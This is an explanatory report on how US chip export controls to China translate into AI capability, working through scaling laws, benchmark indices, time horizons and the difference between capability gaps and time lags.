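# Returns to compute and the effect of chip export controls on AI capability

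## Why does any estimate of what chip controls achieve depend on returns to compute?

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before they ship certain advanced processors, or the machines that make them, to China. The officials who wrote the rules wanted to limit what Chinese AI models can do, and three causal steps connect the restrictions on hardware to that result.

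1. A control changes the chips that a developer can use.
2. The chips limit the developer's compute, the amount of calculation it can spend on training models, running experiments and answering users.
3. The compute, together with data, researchers and ideas, produces a certain level of capability.

Any estimate of what chip controls achieve depends on the return to compute, which is how much capability a developer gains from a given increase in compute or loses from a given cut. If we know only that a rule halved a developer's supply of chips, we can't tell whether its models are slightly worse, much worse, or just as good but late.

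### The controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a presumption of denial for most licence applications, partly to limit China's ability to develop AI for uses contrary to US security interests. The rule reflected a belief about returns to compute. US officials had been following research on scaling laws, the observed pattern that larger training runs yield more capable models, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). If the pattern held, a country without advanced chips would struggle to build advanced models. Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan had named computing hardware,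 along with algorithms and large datasets, as a source of scientific discovery and economic growth in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made the connection to models explicit, arguing that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass US military capabilities. That revision covered more countries and, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, judged chips by their performance density (roughly, processing power for the area of the chip) instead of the speed of the connections between chips.

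Policy since then has both tightened and loosened. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the limits on chips and chipmaking equipment in December 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added a worldwide licensing system, but BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*). In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would approve sales of the Nvidia H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington has ever cleared for China, according to McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of such a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to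 US customers. Meanwhile, Chinese companies had found that they could apparently rent abroad the chips they could not buy, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew up to serve them (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule that extends the controls to this rented compute.

### How large is the deficit in chips?

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI computing vary widely with what they count. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from a Washington think tank, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) and China 4.6 million. That is a ratio of about three to one in national chip stocks, and the ratio in computing power is larger because the American chips are better. McGuire compared yearly production. He calculated that even on aggressive assumptions,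 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Those figures put Nvidia's lead at about twenty to one in 2025 and fifty to one in 2027.

These figures can both be right. Well over half of the Chinese stock in the CSIS projection consists of chips that American firms had modified for the Chinese market, so the stock did not yet reflect China's low domestic production. Both figures also miss some supply. CSIS left out smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis of the November 2026 rule in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that chips rented abroad made up a fifth of China's compute by then, and a third of its compute in clusters large enough to train leading models.

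A national total is also a poor guide to the compute available for any one model. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, and that it could probably already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. On this view, the shortage limits China later, when a single model requires millions of chips. A compute ratio is therefore meaningless without knowing whether it compares national chip stocks, two companies' chips or two training runs.

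### What do developers use compute for?

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. According to CSIS, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip almost 800 years, and 25,000 chips less than twelve days. Real runs take several times longer because chips do not sustain their peak rate, but these figures show why developers want tens of thousands of chips.

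Most of a model's basic abilities come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of data. Post-training then refines the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), one form of post-training, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and a reward for success strengthens the behavior that led to it. Before either stage, researchers use compute for experiments to learn which designs and methods work. Running the finished model to produce answers, called inference, also uses compute. A developer can use more compute at this stage to get better answers, by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem several times.

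A shortage need not affect all of these equally. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects limits on rented compute to hurt mainly the large pretraining runs behind flagship releases. He expects interim releases, which rely on post-training, to suffer sooner from American efforts to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A company can also have enough chips for training but too few for inference. AI Frontiers reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model after releasing it in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand.

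Some chips also deliver less compute than their specifications suggest. AI Frontiers cites press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, many of them in badly run data centres, and McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. A control therefore doesn't reduce the compute a developer can use if it only removes chips that would have sat idle, but it does if the developer has to replace H100s with the same number of Ascends.

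### Why the same deficit can mean little or a great deal

Compute also goes further every year, because researchers find better model designs and training methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. This is called algorithmic progress. For example, according to VOA, the Chinese developer Moonshot attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a developer's new methods need a third of the compute its old ones did, a run of 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old ones. A follower with a tenth of the leader's physical compute but methods twice as efficient has a fifth of the leader's effective compute.

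This report often uses two measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need.

In a hypothetical example, two developers have equally good methods, but the leader's training run uses ten times as much compute as the follower's. The follower's model has a time horizon of one hour. The table gives the time horizon of the leader's model under three invented values for returns to compute.

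| Effect of ten times more training compute on the time horizon | Follower's model | Leader's model | The deficit looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 1.1 | 1 hour | 66 minutes | negligible |
| Multiplies it by 3 | 1 hour | 3 hours | moderate |
| Multiplies it by 30 | 1 hour | 30 hours, nearly four working days | decisive |

The hardware is the same in every row, so even a perfect count of the chips, including smuggled ones, would not let us determine which row applies.

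Writers on the controls disagree in this way, though they seldom describe it as a disagreement about returns. AI Frontiers and McGuire both hold that the controls have badly hurt China's ability to make advanced chips. AI Frontiers says this has "not really" held back Chinese models, because the best of them scored close to American models on benchmarks in mid-2025. McGuire, by contrast, expects chips to matter a great deal. He estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would advance the computing power China can legally acquire at home by at least two to three years, and infers that Chinese laboratories would close the gap with American models much faster.

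Close scores between Chinese and American models are weaker evidence for low returns to compute than they appear. For chip production, AI Frontiers rightly considers what China's main chipmaker would have achieved without the controls, and concludes that it would probably be far larger. For models, it only compares Chinese scores with American ones. This can't show the effect of the controls, because Chinese models might have matched or beaten American ones if their developers had had more chips. Chinese developers might also have kept up by using stockpiled, smuggled or rented chips. In that case, the controls failed to restrict the supply of chips, and the scores are little evidence about returns. AI Frontiers is itself uncertain about the future of scaling laws, and notes that if progress shifts from pretraining to inference, Chinese firms could keep building leading models but struggle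 to run them at scale.

McGuire's inference has the opposite weakness. Years of additional chip supply translate into years of additional capability only if compute is what limits the models. He has some support for this, since DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to compute is its greatest constraint. But a company whose greatest constraint is compute may still gain only a little from each additional chip.

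### Capability gap and time lag

Even if the returns to compute were known, an estimate could take either of two forms. A capability gap is the difference between two developers' best models on one date, measured in ECI points, for example, or as a ratio of time horizons. A time lag is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current capability. The relationship between the two depends on how fast the leader's models improve, which can change, so they are not interchangeable, although people often treat them that way.

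The gap in capability between a leader and a follower can widen while the lag in time shrinks. Suppose the leader has been gaining 10 points a year on some index and the follower's best model scores 10 points lower. The lag is twelve months, because the leader was at the follower's current level a year ago. If the leader instead gains 20 points a year and the gap widens to 15 points, the lag falls to nine months. If the leader slows to 5 points a year and the gap narrows to 7.5, the lag grows to eighteen months. (Each case assumes that the leader has kept up its speed for at least the length of the lag.) A government that wants time to prepare defences before a rival obtains some dangerous capability should care about the lag. If it worries about a contest in which both sides use their best models on the same day, the gap matters more.

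Compute delay, as ChinaTalk uses the term, is the extra time that Chinese firms need, because of the rule, to reach a given amount of compute. With a three-month delay, China has in June the compute it would otherwise have had in March. This compares China with itself without the rule, whereas a time lag compares China with the United States. ChinaTalk says its model covers compute, not capability, and expects the gap between AI models to be narrower than the gap in compute. A follower can learn from what the leader has already done, distil the leader's models, or steal their weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

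A developer that loses compute can delay its next model or release a smaller one. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited in Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That forecast counts the loss entirely as delay, as though the company would wait until it could train the model it had planned. If it released a smaller model on schedule instead, the loss would appear as a capability gap. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has done some of both. Its planned flagship, with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is late, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and the new rule could delay it further. Meanwhile, the company has released an update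 to an existing 750-billion-parameter model, which it says performs as well as models three or four times that size.

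## How much capability does ten times more training compute buy?

Researchers estimate the return to training compute by comparing models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. On the best current fits, ten times more compute removes about 30% of the prediction error that compute can remove, adds about 9 points to a model's ECI score and nearly triples its time horizon. Controlled experiments support the figure for prediction error. The other two figures come from a few families of open models, and either could be wrong by a factor of two.

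### The scaling law

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if the model always gives that token a probability of 1, and it rises as the predictions get worse.

As developers use more compute for pretraining, loss falls along a smooth curve. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version of it:

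L = L₀ + A × C^(−α), with L₀ = 1.7, A = 1070 and α = 0.155

- C is the training compute in FLOP, and L is the lowest loss a developer can reach with it.
- L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can know the first word of an unseen document, for example.
- A × C^(−α) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.
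- A sets the size of the reducible loss at a given compute. Better methods lower A, which has the same effect on loss as multiplying C.
- α is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the reducible loss falls.

The equation gives a reducible loss of 0.143 at 10^25 FLOP, 0.100 at 10^26 FLOP, and 0.070 at 10^27 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute leaves 70% of the reducible loss, because 10^(−0.155) is 0.70, so the absolute gain shrinks from 0.043 for the first increase to 0.030 for the second. The gain is small relative to the total loss, which falls by 2.3% between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, from 1.843 to 1.800.

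The equation holds for a developer that divides its compute well between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose results underlie the equation above, split the reducible loss into two parts. One falls as the number of parameters grows, with an exponent of 0.339, and the other falls as the number of tokens grows, with an exponent of 0.285. With the best division of compute, the exponent for compute is the product of these two exponents divided by their sum, or 0.155. It is lower than either because extra compute has to be split between parameters and tokens.

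### Why the published exponents differ

Two studies made scaling laws a planning tool for developers, but they disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.057. Their fit also implied that a developer with ten times more compute should build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose study is known as Chinchilla after its model, recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. According to Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, developers in the years between the two studies put more of their compute into model size and used much of it inefficiently as a result.

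Pearce and Song trace most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues set up their study. They left out embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. These make up a negligible part of a large model but half of one with 10 million other parameters, and the largest model in the study had only 1.5 billion. Their formula also had no irreducible loss. To test this explanation, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla equation for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, ignored the embeddings and fitted Kaplan's formula. They got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's 0.057, from curves whose true exponent was 0.155 or 0.178. (The higher value comes from Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, who corrected small errors in the original Chinchilla fit.)

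For a follower whose training run has a sixteenth of the leader's compute, the exponents have these consequences:

| Exponent | Fitted by | Reducible loss with ten times more compute | Follower's reducible loss compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.178 | Besiroglu and colleagues | falls 34% | 64% higher |
| 0.155 | Hoffmann and colleagues | falls 30% | 54% higher |
| 0.057 | Kaplan and colleagues | falls 12% | 17% higher |

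The 12% in the bottom row and the 30% in the row above are percentages of different quantities. Kaplan's formula has no irreducible loss, so its 12% is a percentage of total loss. The 30% is a percentage of reducible loss only, and comes to 2.3% of the total at 10^25 FLOP. Kaplan's formula therefore predicts a larger fall in total loss, despite its lower exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also try Kaplan's exponent in an equation that includes irreducible loss, and there the returns are lower. But Kaplan and colleagues did not fit that equation to their data, and Pearce and Song's result suggests that the exponent of 0.057 reflects small models and a missing term. For large models, an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178 is a better estimate.

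OpenAI fitted an equation of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used it to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, according to the survey of scaling studies in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) keeps the two Chinchilla terms but raises their sum to a further power, k, which also multiplies the exponent for compute by k. At the compute of today's largest runs, the revised law and the Chinchilla law differ a hundredfold on the best ratio of training text to parameters. This difference matters to a developer with scarce chips, because dividing compute badly between parameters and training text wastes some of it.

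### From loss to benchmark scores

Governments care about loss only because it helps predict what a model can do. The usual measure of capability is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It starts at chance for small models, climbs over a few tenfold increases in compute, and levels off as it nears 100%.

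*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers a derivation of this shape. It leaves out the irreducible loss, so the model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L), where L is the reducible loss. If an answer takes T tokens and the model must get every one right, its accuracy is e^(−L × T). With α at 0.155, ten times more compute multiplies L × T by 0.70. Accuracy would then rise from 5% to 12%, from 50% to 62%, or from 90% to only 93%, depending on where the model starts. The largest possible gain is about 13 percentage points, for a model that starts near 30%.

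When accuracy is already high, the error rate is roughly L × T, so halving a model's errors requires halving the reducible loss. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that this takes about 90 times more compute. Their derivation is idealised because it treats tokens as independent and assumes that one wrong token makes the whole output wrong, whereas real models often recover from a mistake.

Observed gains are of a similar size. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain of Epoch AI found that above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute is associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the gain is about 17 points, but the results are much more scattered. Both figures come from comparing different companies' models, and newer models do better than older ones,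 so some of the gain may come from better methods.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted a sigmoid directly to models' losses and their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They calculated each loss from the model's size and amount of training data, using the Chinchilla equation, rather than measuring it. Their fit therefore confirms that accuracy rises with scale but adds little evidence that loss itself predicts accuracy.

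Because scores follow a sigmoid, the same deficit in compute can produce a large gap in scores on one test and little or none on another. If a Chinese model scores 93% and an American model scores 95%, the idealised formula implies that the American model had about nine times more effective compute. Two models that both score close to zero on a very hard test could differ by as much. AI Frontiers observed that the best Chinese models scored close to American ones in mid-2025, but depending on the benchmarks, this is compatible with a large difference in compute.

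### How many ECI points?

An index that combines easy and hard tests avoids the ceiling of any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their statistical model assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. It predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal, and the predicted score rises along a sigmoid as capability exceeds difficulty. They used neither release dates nor compute in the fit, yet the estimated capabilities rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points however much compute the developer started with.

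To find the slope, Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three generations of Meta's open Llama family. Models in the same generation share a training recipe, so differences in method don't distort the comparison much. Each time compute increased by a factor of e (about 2.7), capability rose by 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 units in the three generations, averaging 0.168. A tenfold increase equals about 2.3 such steps, so it adds about 0.39 units.

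Epoch AI scales the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, these models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points. Ten times more training compute therefore raises a model's score by about 9 ECI points, with a range of 7 to 11 across the three Llama generations. A sixteenfold deficit in training compute lowers it by about 11 points, with a range of 8 to 13.

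For comparison, 11 points separate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, from GPT-4.5, which followed almost two years later. The best score in the world has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, with better methods and more compute both contributing. By that standard a sixteenfold deficit is substantial, but well short of what would put a developer out of the competition. (Whether the gap would stay at 11 points while both developers grow is a separate question.)

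The range of 7 to 11 understates the uncertainty. As a rough check, Epoch AI's own table of ECI scores gives Llama 3.1 405B 127.7 and Llama 3.1 8B 115.5. Meta trained both on the same text, so the larger model used about 51 times as much compute, which works out to 7 points per tenfold increase. The return is about 10 points per tenfold increase from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but only 3 to 4 from 70 to 405 billion. Llama 2 70B scores 19 points more than Llama 2 7B, with ten times as much compute if both were trained on the same amount of text. Epoch AI's interval for Llama 2 7B runs from 68 to 103, so part of this spread is measurement noise.

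Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low slope for Llama 3.1, which they cannot explain. It still deserves weight, because Llama 3.1 is the most recent of the three generations and includes the largest model. If its slope is typical of large models, the right figure for a leading developer is closer to 7 points than 9. None of the three generations consists of reasoning models, so applying these slopes to the leading models of 2026 is an extrapolation.

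### How much longer a time horizon?

The time horizon is easier to interpret than an index because it is measured in hours of human work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the horizon as a power law in effective compute, so a given percentage increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage, whatever the starting level.

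Whitfill and colleagues start their theoretical argument from the observation that OpenAI's spending on research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew at steady rates from 2018 to 2025. They also assume that experiments drive algorithmic progress, so that the efficiency of methods grows in step with compute. If effective compute and the time horizon both grow at constant rates, and the first causes the second, then the time horizon must grow by the same percentage each time effective compute doubles, which is true only of a power law.

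They then tested the law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same methods. For Llama they ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen they inferred the horizon from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Part of this shortfall came from how the developers divided compute between parameters and text, and correcting for that raised the share of variation explained to 95%. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better still. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

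They use an exponent of 0.454, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%, and ten times more compute multiplies it by 2.8. This is close to the middle case in the earlier hypothetical example. With sixteen times as much compute, the leader's model would have a horizon about 3.5 times as long as the follower's.

Ho and colleagues provide a partial check because they also fitted a formula that converts their capability scale into time horizons. Combined with their average slope, the formula implies that ten times more compute multiplies the horizon by 4.2, with a range of 2.8 to 5.5. The lowest value comes from Llama 3.1 and matches Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 2.8, but this is weak confirmation because both results rely on the same model family.

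These multiples are for a larger training run with unchanged methods. A developer with ten times more compute for everything can also run more experiments and find better methods. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their model in which both experiments and researchers produce algorithmic progress. With the values they quote for OpenAI, the long-run exponent relating the horizon to all research compute is about 0.6, so a tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the horizon by about four. A chip control that shrinks a company's whole stock of compute should therefore reduce capability more than a comparison of two training runs suggests.

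### How much of the difference between models comes from compute?

Each estimate from a model family holds methods fixed but rests on about a dozen models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) instead compares 809 models that companies and smaller developers built with different methods and released between October 2022 and March 2025. It examines whether leading developers owe their position to compute or to proprietary methods, the "secret sauce" of the title.

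Their measure of capability is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing. They convert it to log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, which straightens the sigmoid into a line. They then fit this equation:

log-odds = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect captures advantages, such as good data or engineering, that make one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

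Across all 809 models, β is 0.79 (standard error 0.19), so ten times more compute would raise a model from 50% to 69%. Among the larger models of ten major developers, β is only 0.47, and the same increase would raise a model from 50% to 61%. The lower value is more relevant to chip controls, and it happens to match the gain in the idealised formula above.

Mertens and colleagues also found that compute is the largest identifiable factor in the variation in scores, accounting for 32% of it over the whole sample. Developer effects account for roughly half as much, and 47% remains unexplained. When the sample is limited to major developers, compute's share rises to about 45%.

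They reach a much stronger conclusion about the frontier. They calculate that compute explains 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last. Away from the frontier, the result is nearly the opposite. The table shows their breakdown of the change in log-odds for the best models and for the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15%.

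| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, as published | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, and that growth accounts for more than all of the improvement in scores. At the 15% level, scores hardly changed, but better methods cut the compute needed to reach them 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. If this pattern holds, chip controls can hold back the best model a country produces, but they will not keep any given level of capability out of reach for long.

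The strong result for the frontier depends on the slope used. GPT-4.5 used 3.7 orders of magnitude more training compute than Llama 2 70B, and multiplying 3.7 by the slope for all 809 models gives the 2.9 in the table. The slope for large models from major developers gives 1.7. Compute would then still be the main cause of the improvement, but it would explain only about two thirds of it.

The data for the frontier are also poor. GPT-4.5's compute figure is a third party's guess, as are the figures for most large closed models in the sample. When Mertens and colleagues leave out the models with such estimates, DeepSeek's V3 becomes the best model of the last period, and compute remains the largest positive contributor. But the contributions they list for that comparison add up to 1.2, while the total they print is 2.5, so the exact share of each contributor is unreliable.

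In the same regression, developers differ greatly in efficiency. Microsoft, whose models in the data are mostly small, gets as much from a given amount of compute as a typical small developer would from 60 times more. The factor is about 10 for OpenAI, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen models and 2.3 for DeepSeek, but the estimates for OpenAI and DeepSeek are very uncertain, and DeepSeek's is not clearly different from one. There is no sign in these estimates that Chinese developers as a group have made up for a shortage of chips by using better methods than American companies.

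Efficiency also varies within companies. Even after Mertens and colleagues account for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader with one unusually efficient model, but it could not count on producing one, and the leader also produces some by chance.

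### Why these fits are weak evidence about a chip control

Chip restrictions reduce a developer's compute but leave its engineers, data and past discoveries in place. To predict their effect, a government needs to know how compute affects capability when everything else stays the same. Scaling experiments inside a laboratory come close to measuring this for loss, because researchers choose the compute for each run and keep the training recipe constant. Regressions across companies do not isolate the effect of compute, because the companies that bought the most also did many other things to improve their models.

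OpenAI's research compute, for example, grew exponentially, but its staff also grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Whitfill and colleagues cite. It presumably gathered better data over the same years, and each new model benefited from more published research than the last. An analyst who looks only at compute and capability will credit compute with some of the gains that came from the researchers and data. Mertens and colleagues reduce this problem by including developer and period effects in their regression, but each developer's effect is fixed for the whole sample, and each period lasts nine to twelve months. If a company hired better engineers in the same year it bought more chips, the regression still attributes part of the engineers' contribution to the chips.

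Ho and colleagues also have difficulty separating compute from methods. They estimate algorithmic progress as the part of the rise in capability that compute does not explain. By this estimate, methods become 4 times more efficient each year with the slope from Llama 2, or 20 times with the lower slope from Llama 3.1. Both estimates are consistent with the same history of rising scores, but they have very different implications for a country that loses access to chips and keeps its researchers.

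The return to compute is also harder to estimate because closed laboratories no longer publish the training compute of their leading models. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a contributor from the organisation notes that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Random errors in guesses of models' compute make the estimated return too low. Errors can also make it too high if whoever guesses a model's compute is influenced by how capable the model seems.

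Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the models use to answer. With them included, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, although it remained the main factor. Leading developers now rely heavily on reasoning, so a fit that excludes these models and ends in March 2025 covers only part of what the developers' compute does.

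Comparisons within a model family avoid most of these problems, but they don't show what a company would build if it had fewer chips. Meta, for example, designed its 8-billion-parameter model as the smallest in a range, not around a shortage of chips. A company with a fraction of Meta's chips would redesign its model and training data around the smaller compute budget, and it could distil a stronger model from abroad, so it might lose less capability than the family slope implies. It would also have fewer chips for experiments, which would increase the loss over time. The existing fits don't show which effect is stronger.

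## Does a constant compute ratio give a constant capability gap?

A constant compute ratio does not generally give a constant capability gap. Suppose the leader always trains with r times as much compute as the follower, and both use equally good methods. As their budgets grow, the gap between their models shrinks if each doubling of compute adds less capability than the one before, stays the same if each adds the same amount, and widens if each adds more. The answer therefore depends on how capability is measured. On the best current fits, the gap between the leader's and follower's models shrinks when measured in prediction error, stays steady in ECI points, and widens in hours of time horizon.

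### A constant sixteenfold deficit

If P(C) is the capability a developer gets from C FLOP of training compute, then

gap = P(C) − P(C/r)

If the leader has 16 times as much compute (r = 16), it is four doublings ahead, and the gap is the capability those four doublings add. If both budgets then grow a hundredfold, the leader is still four doublings ahead, but these are later doublings, which may add more or less capability than the earlier ones.

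The table compares a leader at 10^26 FLOP with the same leader at 10^28 FLOP. The figures are calculations from the fits described above, not published results, and they assume the leader starts with a 10-hour time horizon.

| Measure | Gap with the leader at 10^26 FLOP | Gap with the leader at 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (exponent 0.155) | 0.054 | 0.026 |
| ECI (9 points per tenfold increase) | 11 points | 11 points |
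| Time horizon (exponent 0.454) | 7 hours (10 against 2.8) | 58 hours (81 against 23) |

Loss and time horizon both follow power laws, so the ratio between leader and follower stays fixed for each. The follower's reducible loss is always 54% higher, and its time horizon is always about 3.5 times shorter. The absolute gap in reducible loss shrinks as the loss falls towards zero, while the absolute gap in time horizon grows as the horizons lengthen.

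An ideal observer could detect even a loss gap of 0.026 within a paragraph of text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much human-written text such an observer needs to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts the text better. The number of tokens needed is inversely proportional to the loss gap, and is about 50 for the first gap in the table and 100 for the second.

Even at a constant compute ratio, the gap on a single benchmark can widen or narrow, because scores follow an S-shaped curve. If the leader scores 5% on a hard test at 10^26 FLOP and the follower scores 1%, the idealised accuracy formula from the previous section implies that they will score 23% and 10% when the leader reaches 10^28 FLOP. The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 13. On an easy test, the same increase in compute raises their scores from 90% and 85% to 95% and 92%, and the gap shrinks from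 5 points to 3. An analyst who follows only one benchmark could therefore wrongly conclude that chip controls have started or stopped working.

These shifts can happen quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year. If methods also become 2.8 times more efficient each year for both developers, each developer's effective compute rises a hundredfold in less than two years.

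### When the ratio itself grows

The American lead in chips may not stay constant. McGuire's production estimates, for example, imply a ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's of about 20 in 2025 and 50 in 2027. A growing ratio puts the follower more doublings behind, which tends to widen the capability gap, but on some measures each doubling also adds less capability over time, which tends to narrow it.

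Gundlach and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which the leader's spending on training grows exponentially and the follower's never rises above $1,000. They call the follower's models "meek". Their calculation uses three yearly growth factors:

- g_h = 1.4 for hardware, the rise in FLOP per dollar, which benefits both developers.
- g_alg = 2.8 for algorithmic progress, which also benefits both.
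- g_i = 3.57 for spending, which applies only to the leader. They get this by dividing 5, the yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs from 2010 to 2022, by the 1.4 that comes from better hardware.

The follower's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 3.9 a year and the leader's by 14. If both start with C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

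The gap is zero at the start. It widens as the leader pulls ahead, then narrows, because the leader has little reducible loss left to remove while the follower still has plenty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_alg)] / (α × ln g_i)

With α at 0.155, the loss gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader has about 70 times as much compute. After ten years the leader has more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.057, the gap would peak after about nine years by this formula (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten), but that exponent is probably too low for large models.

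The formula counts time from the year when the follower's budget was last enough to train a leading model. For a budget of $1,000, that year was 2017. For a budget of $25,000 to $50,000, which is what OpenAI's GPT-2 cost in 2019, the formula puts the leader's greatest advantage in the early to mid-2020s.

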